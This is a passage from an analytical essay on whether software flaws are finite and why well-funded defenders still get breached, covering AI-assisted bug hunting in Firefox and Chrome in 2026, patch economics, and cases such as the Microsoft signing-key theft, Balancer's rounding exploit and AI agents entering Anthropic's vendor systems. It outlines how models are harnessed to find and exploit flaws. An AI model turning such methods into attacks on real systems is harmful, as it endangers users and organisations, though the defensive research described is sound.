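Shi, Zou and colleagues extended the OpenBSD record to 2020 in *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?* Their counts average about 20 vulnerabilities a year during the original study and about 8 a year afterwards. They concluded that both OpenBSD and Firefox had become more secure, although newer code was not necessarily better than old code. One of their measures makes recent releases look more secure than they are, because it counts only flaws that have been found, and people have had less time to find flaws in those releases. Still, the drop in vulnerabilities per year suggests that the trend Ozment and Schechter found was not short-lived.

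The 114 vulnerabilities found after the original study show the limits of that progress. OpenBSD's old flaws seem few enough that people could eventually find them all, but programmers keep adding code with new flaws. A vendor could introduce fewer flaws by adding less code, but its customers want new features.

### What no program can decide

Some researchers argue that no amount of searching could ever be enough. They start from the halting problem, which is to find a checker that can always tell correctly, for any program and its input, whether the program will finish or run forever. The mathematician Alan Turing proved in 1936 that such a checker cannot exist.

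No such checker can exist. If one did, a programmer could use it in a new program, D, which takes the text of any program and checks whether that program would stop if given its own text as input. D then runs forever if the answer is yes and stops if the answer is no. When D is given its own text, the checker is therefore wrong either way, because D runs forever if the answer is that it will stop, and stops if the answer is that it will run forever.

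Rice's theorem extends this to any property of behaviour that some programs have and others lack, such as ever sending out a password. Suppose a checker could always tell whether a program does this. To find out whether some program P stops, a programmer could write a new program that runs P sealed off from everything else and sends out the password if and only if P finishes. Running the checker on the new program would then show whether P stops, which would solve the halting problem, and that is impossible. Questions like these are undecidable, meaning that no single procedure can answer them correctly for every program.

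### From undecidable to unlimited

Spring concludes from these theorems that undiscovered vulnerabilities are practically unlimited, so defenders should always expect another one and concentrate on patching quickly and building networks that keep working after a break-in. The theorems assume unlimited memory, which real computers don't have. But a phone program that can use 3.5 gigabytes has more than 10^8,000,000,000 possible states, too many for anyone to check. Spring adds that a network connection in effect gives a program unlimited memory.

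The theorems don't support a conclusion that strong, because they only rule out a single checker that works for every program. They don't determine whether a particular browser is secure or whether its developers could prove it. Spring accepts that a complete test could exist for a single program that is known to stop, and that verification, or mathematically proving properties of a program, works well for specific kinds of flaw. Researchers have already proved important properties of individual programs, such as the operating system core seL4. A phone's own memory has a finite number of states, and data arriving over the network doesn't change that number.

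Undecidability also doesn't imply a large number of flaws. A program might have no vulnerabilities even if nobody could prove it. Spring mistakenly treats "undecidable" as meaning "uncountable". A set is uncountable if no list, even an endless one, could include all its members. An endless list could include every possible program, starting with the shortest, so programs are countable, and so are the ones with a particular flaw, though it may be impossible to tell which ones have it.

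The enormous number of states is a better argument, but checking a large number of cases doesn't have to take long. We can know that doubling any whole number gives an even one without trying them all. Programmers can reason about loops similarly, and Spring explains how one short statement can cover all 2^8192 states of a kilobyte of memory. He replies that even with such a statement for every kilobyte, the statements could combine in about 10^1,000,000 ways. Some methods of proof avoid this by showing that changes in one part of memory can't affect another. Spring still objects that these methods deal with particular kinds of flaw, so somebody has to decide in advance which kinds to rule out. That takes skilled people and foresight, and money can buy at least some of both.

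Developers could also avoid some of the undecidability by using simpler input formats. A program can check its input completely if the format is simple enough, but the formats of PDF files and web pages are too complex. Few developers have adopted the tools for simpler formats, and Spring thinks economic pressure to release products quickly may be one reason.

In *Vulnerability Abundance*, Leverett and van der Ham-de Vos (2026) try to settle the question with an example. They wrote a 622-line program with 11 deliberate vulnerabilities. Each run generates a new piece of code with five more, so after k runs there are 11 + 5k. One of the five is an overflow of a space that holds 16 characters in the first piece, 17 in the next, and so on. Each piece is a separate component that needs its own patch. They argue that every flaw would qualify for its own entry under the rules of the CVE list, the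 public catalogue that numbers disclosed vulnerabilities. Because k can grow without limit, the number of vulnerabilities can too.

They expected critics to object that they had simply built a machine for making flaws, and they answered that a vulnerability counts however it came about. That is a fair answer to whether infinitely many vulnerabilities are possible, but it doesn't help anyone judge a browser, which nobody designed to produce flaws. Even in their own program, all the generated flaws come from five templates. A programmer who corrected the templates would prevent infinitely many later flaws with little work, much as Anderson's new compiler would remove half a million bugs at once.

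Leverett and van der Ham-de Vos concede that developers may be able to find and patch every vulnerability in a particular well-engineered program. They also point out that attackers use very few of the flaws researchers publish. At the end of 2025, the US government's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities had 1,484 entries, while the CVE list had more than 200,000. One reason is that each exploit takes work, and they expect AI could change this quickly. But they also cite a study by the research institute RAND in which zero-days lasted 6.9 years on average. That fits Anderson's assumption that different people find different flaws.

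### Guarantees and their assumptions

Böhme also concludes that we must assume any sufficiently large system has exploitable flaws, but he has better reasons. He mainly argues that a proof of security covers only the properties somebody wrote down, in a model of the software, and only if certain assumptions are true. An attacker can look for a property nobody thought of, a detail the model leaves out, or a false assumption. Undecidability is a small part of his case, and he remarks that theoretical limits have never stopped progress in practice.

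For example, in 2018 Google added a photo-cropping tool to Android, its phone operating system. In 2023 researchers found that the cropped-out part of the picture was still in the file, so people who had cropped the number out of a picture of a credit card could have sent it to others anyway. A proof that the tool met its specification would not have helped if the specification didn't say that cropping must delete the removed part.

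Assumptions can fail even when experts have stated them carefully. Böhme describes a study of two hardware designs for protecting sensitive programs, both with proofs of security. The researchers identified nine assumptions and found a way to attack the designs through each. The proofs about seL4 did not cover the tiny timing differences that the Spectre attack uses to work out secrets.

Böhme compares security methods to fishing nets that always let some fish through. When a method misses a flaw, he argues, developers should fix the flaw and also improve the method. His examples show how guarantees fail, but not how often they fail or how much harder they made the attackers' work. An attacker who has to measure a processor's timing has a harder job than one who can type in an overlong name. In terms of Gordon and Loeb's model, Böhme gives a good reason to doubt that spending can reduce the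 probability of a breach to zero, but he doesn't estimate how low it can go.

Böhme's list of fundamental challenges also includes incentives. The security team for Microsoft's Edge browser found that turning off one feature that speeds up web pages could block half of the Chrome exploits that attackers had used. He gives this as an example of speed taking priority over security. A browser maker that had to pay for break-ins might turn the feature off despite the slower pages, and could then stop many attacks without finding any new flaws.

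## Firefox and Chrome in 2026: what happened when finding flaws became cheap

In 2026 AI models made it far cheaper to search a program for vulnerabilities. Browser makers started using them before any law made companies pay for break-ins, so the year works as a rough experiment. If the cost of finding flaws had been the main obstacle, browser makers should have fixed many more once that cost fell. They did fix many more, though they then struggled to keep up with the repairs. The experiment isn't clean, because attackers could use similar models, which gave browser makers a stronger incentive to fix flaws at the same time.

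### How a model finds a flaw

Before 2026, Mozilla relied mainly on expert code review and fuzzing to find flaws. Fuzzing runs a program on huge numbers of generated inputs to see if any crash it, but it covers some parts of a browser poorly, and experts are scarce. Mozilla also tried having language models read the code, but early ones such as GPT-4 raised too many false alarms. Engineers need much longer to rule out a plausible false report than the seconds in which a model can produce it.

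Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) credits the change to better models and to a harness, which is software that lets a model test its own guesses. Mozilla picks a file or function and, in effect, tells the model that the code contains a bug. The model reads the code, works out what might go wrong, writes a test, such as a web page, that should trigger the fault, and runs it in Firefox. A tool called AddressSanitizer reports any use of memory that the program should not touch. If the fault appears, Mozilla's engineers get a test they can repeat; otherwise, the model can try another idea. Mozilla runs many of these searches at once on separate virtual machines, then removes duplicate findings and sorts the rest by urgency.

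One of the flaws resembles the example of a name that is too long for its space. Firefox stored a number describing a table's layout in a space that holds values up to 65,535, and a check blocked larger values. A page could bypass the check with a table of more than 65,535 rows and a special setting for a cell's height. The test page was tiny, yet fuzzing had missed the flaw for years. Two other flaws had been in Firefox for 15 and 20 years.

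Firefox runs each website in a sandbox, a separate process with few permissions, so an attacker usually needs one flaw to take over the sandbox and another to escape from it. To look for escapes, Mozilla lets the model rewrite the code inside the sandbox, as if an attacker already controlled it.

### The surge in fixes

The AI company Anthropic started looking for flaws in Firefox with its model Claude Opus 4.6. Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues (2026) write in *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* that the model reported a serious memory flaw after twenty minutes. By the time they had confirmed and submitted it, Claude had found fifty more inputs that crashed the browser. In two weeks they scanned nearly 6,000 files and sent Mozilla 112 reports, which included 22 vulnerabilities. Mozilla rated 14 of those as high severity, almost a fifth as many high-severity vulnerabilities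 as it had fixed in all of 2025.

Anthropic's next model, Claude Mythos Preview, was so good at hacking that in April the company declined to release it to the public. Instead, it gave selected companies and government bodies access through Project Glasswing so that they could find and fix flaws in their own systems. An early version of Mythos found 271 flaws in Firefox that Mozilla fixed in a single release. Mozilla rated 180 of them high, 80 moderate and 11 low. A high rating means that normal use, such as visiting a web page, could trigger the flaw. Such a flaw would not necessarily let an attacker take over the computer on its own, and Mozilla generally doesn't build exploits to find out.

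Mozilla fixed 423 security flaws in April, compared with 258 in all of 2025, according to the monthly figures in Willison (2026). Besides the 271, outsiders reported 41 and Mozilla found the other 111 itself. Of those 111, about a third came from Mythos, a third from other models and a third from other methods such as fuzzing. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber had found 81 more and suggested fixes, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026).

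Google had a similar experience with Chrome. Google's *Stronger with every update* (2026) describes a harness built around its own model, Gemini, which found a sandbox escape that had been in Chrome for more than 13 years. By Google's count, it fixed 1,072 flaws in the two versions of Chrome it released in June. The previous 23 versions, over two years, had 1,036 fixes between them. Some reports give 429 for June, but that figure covers only the first release of Chrome 149, according to Security Boulevard's *Google Patches 429 Chrome Vulnerabilities in Major Browser Update* (2026). Three updates to Chrome 149 added 28, 74 and 33 fixes, according to Google's *Stable Channel Update for Desktop* (2026) and the copies of its notes in Mondoo's *CHROME 2026 06 08* (2026) and *CHROME 2026 06 16* (2026). Google lists another 433 in the first release of Chrome 150, and those five releases add up to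 997.

Microsoft issued 1,461 patches in October, more than the 1,247 it issued in all of 2025, according to 凤凰网's *AI发现了互联网隐藏多年的漏洞，修复它们的人快忙不过来了* (2026), a Chinese summary of a New York Times report. On 13 November, the security company VulnCheck counted 100,222 publicly catalogued vulnerabilities (CVEs) for the year, according to Cornelißen's *100.000 CVEs* (2026). A rival count reached 97,664 the next morning, compared with 48,150 for all of 2025. VulnCheck's Josh Bressers attributes most of what the company is seeing to AI-assisted searches for flaws. Project Glasswing directly supplied little of it, since VulnCheck credits Anthropic with only 442 CVEs.

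Changes in how companies count flaws can also inflate these totals. Mozilla used to group the memory flaws it found itself, so three CVEs in April's Firefox 150 covered 316 bugs. It now publishes a separate advisory for each flaw. Braun and Kerschbaumer (2026) warn in *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3* that CVE counts alone are an unreliable measure of security, because vendors don't have to assign CVEs to flaws they discover internally.

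### Holley's claim that the flaws will run out

Bobby Holley, Firefox's chief technology officer, argues in Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* (2026) that defenders can now win. Attackers have had the advantage, he says, because a browser is too large to defend completely with the old tools, while an attacker can put months of expert work into finding a single flaw. That advantage depends on experts finding flaws that machines miss, and Holley reports that Mozilla has seen no kind of flaw that people can find and Mythos can't. If so, defenders can now find, with far less work, the flaws that used to take attackers months.

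Holley also reports that the best human researchers could have found every flaw Mythos has found. He therefore doubts that stronger models will find strange new kinds of flaw. People designed Firefox in separate parts so that they could reason about it, which limits how complicated its flaws can be. He concludes that "the defects are finite" and that defenders will be able to find them all.

In a footnote, Holley adds the condition that critical software such as browsers should stay understandable to people. As AI writes more code, programs may become too complicated for people to understand, and their flaws may become harder to find at least as fast as the models get better at finding them.

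The defects are finite, but so were the million bugs in Anderson's example. What matters in practice is whether Mozilla can remove flaws faster than its programmers add them, and how many remain. We can't tell either from Holley's comparison, because it leaves out flaws that neither people nor Mythos can find. Two weeks later, his colleagues wrote that they "haven't bottomed on all the latent bugs".

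Throughout 2025, Mozilla fixed between 17 and 31 security flaws a month in Firefox. Models then found hundreds more in the spring of 2026. Shi, Zou and colleagues had earlier concluded from Firefox's vulnerability record that it was becoming more secure. They may still be right, but a low count can also just mean that one way of searching has stopped finding much.

The failure of one kind of attack is better evidence for Holley's view. Researchers had escaped the sandbox several times by tampering with prototypes, the shared templates from which objects in a web program take their behaviour. Mozilla removed this whole family of flaws with one design change, which stopped anyone from altering prototypes in the privileged part of Firefox, rather than repairing each case separately. When Mozilla read the records of the AI searches, it found many attempts at this kind of escape, all blocked by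 the change.

### How to tell whether flaws are running out

If flaws are running out, the same amount of searching should find fewer new ones each time. Suppose Mozilla set aside one version of Firefox, ran the same model on it for the same number of hours each month, and fixed the flaws it found. Monthly counts of 100, 50 and 25 would suggest a total of about 200 flaws that this model could find. Counts of 100, 98 and 101 would suggest that the model had found only a small fraction of the flaws it could find.

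The published Firefox figures don't form such a series. The table includes the release counts from Antipov's *Mozilla насчитала 76 уязвимостей в Firefox и почти половину назвала критическими* (2026) and TecStudio's *Firefox 159 corrige 167 falhas de segurança descobertas com IA da OpenAI* (2026).

| Time in 2026 | Number | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| February | 22 | Vulnerabilities from two weeks of searching with Claude Opus 4.6 |
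| April | 271 | Flaws from Claude Mythos Preview, with fixes in Firefox 150 |
| April | 423 | All security fixes in the month |
| Late September | 76 | Vulnerabilities in one release |
| Late October | 167 | Security fixes in Firefox 159 |
| By November | 81 | Flaws from GPT-6 Cyber |

The drop from 271 to 81 could mean that fewer flaws were left, but OpenAI may also have searched for less time or in different parts of the browser. Neither these counts nor the Chrome and Microsoft totals come with a measure of search effort, so they can't show whether flaws are running out.

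Researchers could estimate the number left from two searches of the same code, with a method that biologists use to count fish. They catch some fish, mark them and put them back, then see how many of a second catch have marks. For software, let n1 and n2 be the numbers of flaws that two independent searches find, and m the number that both find. The estimated total is

N = n1 × n2 / m.

Suppose one team finds 200 flaws, another finds 100, and 50 are on both lists. The first team found half of the second team's flaws, so it probably found about half of all the flaws, which puts the total at about 400. The two teams together found 250, so about 150 remain undiscovered.

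The method assumes that the searches are independent and that all flaws are equally easy to find. Neither assumption is likely to hold for two AI models that learned from similar data and use similar tools. If both find the easy flaws, the overlap is too large and the estimate is too low. The browser in the example could have another 1,000 flaws that neither team could find, and the estimate would still be 400.

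Both teams must also search the same version. If Mozilla repairs the first team's 200 flaws before the second team starts, the lists can't overlap. So Mythos's 271 flaws can't be compared this way with GPT-6 Cyber's 81, which were all new to Mozilla.

The only reported overlap seems to come from a critic, Davi Ottenheimer, who runs a security consultancy and thinks the alarm about Mythos is marketing. Security Boulevard's *Mozilla Fixes Record 423 Firefox Bugs in One Month* reports that Ottenheimer used two cheaper Anthropic models to find eight vulnerabilities in two minutes for 75 cents. Two of the eight matched flaws that Mythos had found. Ottenheimer is right that Mozilla never published a comparison with cheaper models, but two matches are far too few for an estimate, since one match fewer would double it.

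### From finding to fixing

Google says that after someone finds a flaw, engineers must judge how serious it is, fix it and release an update, and users must restart the browser. AI has not made all of those steps easier at the same rate.

OpenAI and Anthropic gave Mozilla free use of their models, but Mozilla still has to pay the engineers who repair the flaws. The Firefox team now spends 27% of its engineering effort on security flaws, up from about 10% a year earlier, according to 何 (2026), in *AI抓漏量暴增 Firefox團隊近三成精力疲於修補漏洞*. About a sixth of the team's effort has therefore moved to security from other work, such as new features. More than 100 people contributed code to the spring repairs. Ajit Varma, the head of Firefox, is fairly optimistic that the team can fix flaws before attackers use them.

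Smaller projects have a harder time keeping up with reports of flaws. Axios' *Mozilla fixes 22 security flaws flagged by Anthropic's AI* (2026) points out that Mozilla has far more resources than many open-source projects. Matteo Collina, chief technology officer of a start-up, also helps maintain Node.js, a programming tool that Uber and Netflix use. In February, Node.js received 4.6 times its usual number of vulnerability reports. Collina now works seven days a week and leaves AI agents running at night. He expects the flood to get ten times worse, 凤凰网 reports. Another project, curl, stopped paying for reports in January because it couldn't cope with the number.

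Even a known flaw can take a lot of work to repair. In July the security company Calif began searching PHP, a programming language behind about 70% of websites, and found a flaw more than ten years old that could let attackers run their own code on a site. The repair involved about 200 files and took several organisations weeks of secret work. *The AI-Discovered Bug That Could Have Become a Cybersecurity Disaster* (Booth, 2026) describes how details leaked and attempted attacks surged before the repair was complete. Some operators took their sites offline from 21 October, according to *AI Speeds Software Bug Discovery, Narrowing Defenders' Patch Window* (EconoTimes, 2026).

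As Rescorla warned, publishing a fix also helps attackers, who can compare the old code with the new to find the flaw. In October, Mozilla saw signs that the AI model GLM 5.3 could turn a Firefox patch into an attack on older versions, according to *Патч Firefox теперь подсказывает хакерам, как ломать старые версии* (Antipov, 2026).

Writing exploits was still difficult for models early in the year. Ben Asher and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the Firefox flaws it had found and spent about $4,000 on several hundred attempts to exploit them. It succeeded with two of the flaws, and only in a test version of the browser without the sandbox. By November, OpenAI said that GPT-6 Cyber had written 948 working exploits that gave a user extra powers on the Linux operating system. The two tests are not directly comparable, but defenders can no longer assume that attackers will need months to exploit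 a flaw.

This also changes Rescorla's old argument against publishing flaws, which depended on attackers being unlikely to find the same ones. If attackers can run a similar model on the same code, they will probably find some of the same flaws, so keeping them secret becomes riskier. Vendors have responded by releasing fixes sooner. Firefox moved to a faster schedule in September, and Canonical, which publishes a version of Linux, adopted a two-week cycle, as Slashdot's *AI Finds So Many Linux Bugs* (2026) reports.

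Faster releases leave less time for testing. A good patch must remove the flaw without breaking anything else, and Ben Asher and colleagues found that models write better patches when they can check both automatically. But a company's test suite can't cover every system its customers run. Silverman (2026) reports in *Microsoft President Warns of More Tech Outages in Coming Months* that Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, warned in November that patching at this speed raises the risk of failures, especially on old equipment.

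Smith said AI had not caused Microsoft's own outage that month. IANS's *Race to fix AI-exposed security flaws risks more outages, warns Microsoft* (2026) reports that he blamed an interaction between software from four months earlier, a newer update and a change in network traffic. Still, this is the kind of failure we should expect from Blaze's argument about components, and hurried patching makes it more likely.

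### Cost, incentives and what remains hard

For browsers, the cost of finding flaws was a large part of the problem. The new AI method spread within months and with little outside pressure, as the difficulty explanation predicts. Schneier's prediction that vendors wouldn't bother with security technology until they were liable looks wrong here. Mozilla put more of its engineers on security, whereas a vendor that didn't care could have used AI to find the same 20 flaws a month for less money. A firm in Gordon and Loeb's model may also put more into security when its money starts to buy more protection.

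That doesn't rule out neglect by the browser makers. Google could have afforded many more expert researchers in 2024, and nobody knows how many of its 1,072 flaws they would have found. Some of that work might have benefited Chrome's users as a group by more than it cost, even if the benefit to Google alone was smaller than the cost. The free models and the new threat from attackers also make it hard to attribute the change to lower cost alone. Fear did prompt other companies to act. The Information's *'Nobody's Ready'* reports that after the October incidents, the head of the start-up Atomicwork told about 30 engineers to drop everything else and work on security.

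It is also too early to say whether users are safer. According to VulnCheck, attackers exploit a steady 1.4% or so of CVEs. If the share was the same in 2025, the number of exploited flaws has risen from about 670 to about 1,400. Attackers might be spreading the same number of break-ins over more flaws, but there is no sign in those figures that break-ins have fallen. Matthew Prince, head of the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, expects two terrible years, with a flaw that affects the whole internet about once a week, and then a much safer internet.

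Incentives explain more of the trouble at projects like Node.js. Large companies depend on the code, but much of the repair work falls on people those companies don't pay. More money would help directly, because the projects already have confirmed flaws and people who know how to fix them.

Money helps less with equipment that has no way to receive a fix. Technopolis News' *Satya Nadella says much of US critical infrastructure is unpatchable* (2026) quotes Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, who gave the examples of built-in software and the cooling systems in buildings, many of them connected to the internet. Their manufacturers may have saved money by leaving out a way to update them. Making manufacturers liable now might improve future machines, but owners of existing ones would still have to disconnect or replace them.

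## Break-ins at the NSA, Microsoft and cryptocurrency protocols

Break-ins at rich, well-motivated defenders are strong evidence for the difficulty explanation only if the victim was the one in a position to prevent the break-in, and the attackers got in through software rather than, say, a dishonest employee. It is hard to find a case that clearly meets both conditions.

### The NSA's hacking tools

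The National Security Agency (NSA) gathers intelligence for the United States, partly by breaking into foreign computers. In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing the agency's hacking tools. The first tools exploited flaws in products from companies such as Cisco and Fortinet, according to Fortune (2016). In 2017 the group published EternalBlue, an exploit for Windows. Other attackers used it that year in WannaCry, as De Tomas Colatin records in *The Shadow Brokers publishing the NSA vulnerabilities (2016)*. WannaCry was ransomware that spread around the world, locking victims' files and demanding payment.

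Few organisations have more reason than the NSA to guard their secrets. GigaLaw's *NSA Still Evaluating Impact of Hacking by 'Shadow Brokers'* (2017) reports broad agreement that the Shadow Brokers leak had already done far more damage than Edward Snowden, the contractor who fled with four laptops of classified material in 2013.

But investigators have never publicly established how the group got the tools. In September 2016, the officials leading the inquiry doubted that someone like Snowden had leaked the tools or that Russia had hacked the agency's headquarters, Fortune reported. Fifteen months into the inquiry, officials still didn't know whether the cause was a hack, an insider or both. One theory is that hackers found the tools on a server the NSA used for its attacks. CyberScoop pointed out that this wouldn't explain how the group also got an internal slide presentation.

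The FBI arrested a contractor, Harold Martin, for taking classified material, but the Shadow Brokers stayed active while he was in custody. According to *Ghost hackers* (2026), prosecutors have still charged nobody with the leak, and the most widely credited theory is that a Russian spy agency created the group for propaganda. Even if that is right, we don't know how the spies got the tools. If an employee carried them out of the building, the leak provides almost no evidence about how hard it is to write secure software.

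Even though the NSA had strong reasons to keep its secrets, there was still an externality, because much of the harm from losing the tools fell on the people whose computers WannaCry locked. Those people were exposed partly because the agency had kept a Windows flaw secret for its own use, as Anderson had expected intelligence agencies to do.

Tests that Anthropic ran with US intelligence agencies in 2026 give better evidence that security is hard. A US official told the Associated Press, in a story carried by KIRO 7, that Anthropic's Mythos model had found vulnerabilities in highly secure government systems within hours. The owners of those systems presumably cared a great deal about security, but the systems still had flaws they didn't know about. The official cautioned that the model had not necessarily been able to exploit the flaws that quickly, so we can't infer from this how easily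 an attacker could have got in.

### Microsoft's signing key

In May and June 2023, hackers linked to China broke into the mailboxes of 22 organisations and more than 500 people on Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service. The victims included the US commerce secretary and the US ambassador to China, and the hackers took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of government and industry experts, investigated, and its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) explains how the hackers got in.

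When someone logs in to their email, Microsoft issues a token, a digital pass that identifies them to the email service. Microsoft signs the token with a secret key so that the service can check that it is genuine. The hackers had obtained a signing key from 2016, which let them make their own tokens. That key should have worked only for personal accounts. But at customers' request, Microsoft had started listing the keys for personal and business accounts together, and it had not properly updated the code that distinguishes them. With the key and this flaw, the hackers could open essentially any Exchange Online account.

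Microsoft had meant to retire the key in March 2021. It replaced keys for personal accounts by hand, and in 2021, after this process led to a major outage, it stopped replacing them. Its system for business accounts already replaced keys automatically. Microsoft intended to do the same for personal accounts but had not yet done so, and nothing alerted its engineers that an old key was still in use. The company investigated 46 theories of how the hackers had stolen the key and still didn't know the answer when the review ended.

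The board concluded that the intrusion "was preventable and should never have occurred", and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. Its best evidence is a comparison with Microsoft's competitors. Security researchers have linked the same hackers to break-ins at Google in 2009 and at the security company RSA in 2011. Google redesigned its login system after the 2009 attacks. It now keeps a record of every token it issues where possible, so a forged token fails because it isn't in the record. Amazon ties each signature to one request, so an attacker can't reuse it for another. Each safeguard the board recommended was already used by at least one major provider.

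The methods therefore existed and competitors could afford them, but Microsoft, one of the richest companies in the world, had not adopted them. That supports the incentive explanation, as does the way the break-in was discovered. Microsoft was best placed to detect the attack but learned of it from a customer, the State Department. The department's staff had written their own alert, using a log that Microsoft supplied only to customers who paid for a premium service. The British victims had no such log.

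The argument from rich victims fails here because the State Department had a strong reason to protect its email but couldn't repair Microsoft's login system. Microsoft had the money and ability to repair it, but less motivation, because most of the harm fell on its customers.

Difficulty still played a part. The flaw came from an interaction between two systems, which is the kind of problem Blaze described, and replacing keys was risky enough to cause an outage. The board also had the benefit of hindsight. Investigators who know how an attack worked can easily list the precautions that would have stopped it, but engineers have to choose among many possible precautions beforehand. But Microsoft and its competitors had all seen what happened in 2009, and the competitors made better choices before the attack, so hindsight can't explain the whole difference.

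### Balancer's rounding error

The best evidence that security is hard would be a break-in at a well-motivated defender with a simple system, as suggested in the first section. Break-ins at smart contracts come fairly close. A smart contract is a small program that holds money directly and runs on a blockchain, a public record kept by many computers. Anyone can read the code, and anyone who finds the right flaw can take the money within minutes. The developers therefore have a strong reason to get the code right, and it is short enough for experts to examine closely.

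Balancer runs contracts that pool users' cryptocurrencies for other people to trade. On 3 November 2025 an attacker drained many of these pools. Bloomberg's *Hack Drains Over $100 Million From Crypto Protocol Balancer* (2025) quoted an estimate that day of about $128 million in losses. In *How an Attacker Drained $128M from Balancer Through Rounding Error Exploitation*, Barda, Zaikin and Vanunu (2025) reported that the attacker took $128.64 million in under 30 minutes.

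The contracts rounded some amounts in a direction that favoured the attacker. Rounding errors are normally negligible, as when 1,000,000.9 units are rounded down to 1,000,000, but rounding 9.9 down to 9 produces an error of 9%. The attacker combined many carefully chosen trades in one batch so that such errors added up until the contract undervalued shares in the pool. The attacker then profited from the false price and repeated the process.

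People had noticed the rounding. According to Rekt's *Balancer*, a comment above the faulty function described the rounding's expected impact as "minimal", and the security company Trail of Bits had raised a similar concern about another type of Balancer pool nearly four years earlier. The developers apparently hadn't worked out what the rounding could do when combined with a batch of trades.

Reports of the theft often stress how many times experts had audited the code. Secure Blink counts eleven audits, and CryptoNewz's *How a Tiny Rounding Error Ignited Balancer’s $128M Multi-Chain DeFi Exploit* counts ten. But an audit covers only the version of the code that the auditors saw. Brener, Lo Buglio and colleagues (2025), of the auditing company OpenZeppelin, write that their company examined Balancer before its developers introduced the weakness, so not all of those audits could have found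 it.

The attacker took about 29% of the funds in Balancer. AMBCrypto reports that the total fell from $443 million to $186 million. The theft explains only half of that $257 million drop, though AMBCrypto calls all of it a loss. Frightened users probably withdrew most of the rest. By AMBCrypto's count, others soon recovered about $33 million of the stolen funds, which cuts the net loss to 22%.

Balancer's loss rate isn't directly comparable with that of British card fraud, which costs 5.7p per £100 spent. Balancer's rate is about 500 times higher, but it covers one protocol (a set of contracts run as a service) on its worst day, while the card rate covers a whole country's payments over a year. Balancer's rate is also a share of money held, not money spent. A fair loss rate for smart contracts has to include the protocols that lost nothing. If 100 protocols each held $443 million and one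 of them lost 29% of its money in a year, the group's loss rate would be 29 cents per $100 held.

Balancer is still the strongest of these cases for the view that security is hard. Its developers had paid for repeated audits and their business depended on the contracts, yet a small arithmetic error let attackers steal more than half the funds in them. The stolen money belonged to users, so the developers didn't bear the whole loss, but a theft that large is a severe penalty for a company that depends on attracting deposits.

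The flaw was avoidable, though. Trail of Bits' *Balancer hack analysis and guidance for the DeFi ecosystem* (2025) confirms that the next version of Balancer didn't have it. It recommends more fuzzing, as well as monitoring and secondary controls that could limit the damage from a flaw every tester missed. However, people watching for an attack would have had less than half an hour to react.

### Anthropic's business systems

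Anthropic needs to protect, above all, its models' weights, the numbers that a model learns in training, because anyone who stole them could run the models without its permission. In October 2026 the security start-up Cathedral said that its AI agents had found a way into Anthropic's internal systems in less than 12 hours. Cathedral was working under a programme in which Anthropic invites outsiders to look for flaws. Former staff of the US Department of Government Efficiency had founded the company only months earlier.

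The agents got in through software that Anthropic had bought from other companies for tasks such as administration and sales. Cathedral says the agents reached meeting transcripts, details of salaries and job offers, and Slack messages about advanced models. The suppliers and the exact flaws remain secret (Chowdhary, 2026, *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours*).

Anthropic confirmed the break-in but called it limited. It said Cathedral had first spent days trying to break into Anthropic's own software and had given up (Tangermann, 2026, *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours*). Anthropic's monitoring flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and the company cut off access the same day. 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese summary of the Washington Post story, adds that the researchers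 saw some business contacts and basic account records. They did not reach customers' conversations with the models, the source code or the weights.

The two companies also disagree about what the test means. In its draft report, Cathedral calls the test a wake-up call for American companies, because weaknesses in ordinary business software were enough to endanger one of the most advanced of them. Anthropic says Cathedral exaggerated the implications for national security, broke some of the programme's rules and didn't disclose everything it had done. Cathedral replies that it accessed as little data as possible. Cathedral gains from an alarming result because it sells security tools to companies and the government, while Anthropic gains from a reassuring one.

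Alex Stamos, head of security at another AI company, reviewed the report at the Post's invitation. According to 凤凰网, he thought Cathedral had found a significant problem. He thought connecting outside software to a company's systems is risky for everyone and hard to manage, but that Anthropic could have done better.

Both explanations fit that judgement. A supplier of sales software has less to lose from a break-in at Anthropic than Anthropic does, so it has less reason to prevent one. But Anthropic chose its suppliers and decided what to connect to their software. It also had some power over them, since after the test it switched the software off until they confirmed repairs. A company can reduce this risk by using fewer outside products, but writing its own or doing without is expensive.

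### Why break-ins are a biased sample

A large organisation has many ways in. Examples include its employees' computers, its suppliers' programs, and the laptops of companies it has just bought, one of which let the Exchange hackers into Microsoft's corporate network in 2021. Let n be the number of entry points and q the probability that any one of them fails in a given year. If they fail independently, the probability that at least one fails is

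1 − (1 − q)^n.

With 5,000 entry points and q = 0.001, the chance of a break-in each year is 99.3%. Each entry point fails only once in a thousand years on average, yet the organisation should expect a break-in nearly every year. It could make every entry point ten times safer, close 4,500 of them, or put a second barrier behind each one to stop nine in ten intruders. Any one of these would be a huge improvement but would still leave a 39% chance of a break-in each year.

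The formula helps explain why careful organisations still suffer break-ins, much as Anderson's arithmetic about bugs did. But companies influence the number of entry points by choosing how many products to connect. Real entry points also don't fail independently. If all 5,000 ran the same program and always failed together, the chance of a break-in would be only 0.1%, but a successful attacker would get in everywhere at once. Break-ins also differ greatly in how much they expose. The key stolen from Microsoft opened almost any mailbox, while the agents that got into Anthropic's sales software did not reach the weights.

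The same formula applies to repeated attempts. Suppose a small firm stops 95% of attempted break-ins and faces ten a year, while a bank stops 99.9% and faces 2,000. The chance of at least one break-in that year is 40% for the small firm and 86% for the bank, even though each attempt on the bank is fifty times less likely to succeed. Someone who looked only at which organizations had been broken into would conclude that the bank's security was worse, or that its spending on security had been useless.

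Successful defences also rarely become public. We know about Cathedral's days of failure only because Anthropic mentioned them while disputing the rest of the story. Intelligence agencies have good reasons to keep quiet about attacks they have stopped. Ten known break-ins would mean security was hopeless if there were twelve attempts, but excellent if there were ten million. Some successful attacks stay secret too. If the State Department hadn't paid for the extra log, the theft of its email might have gone on much longer.

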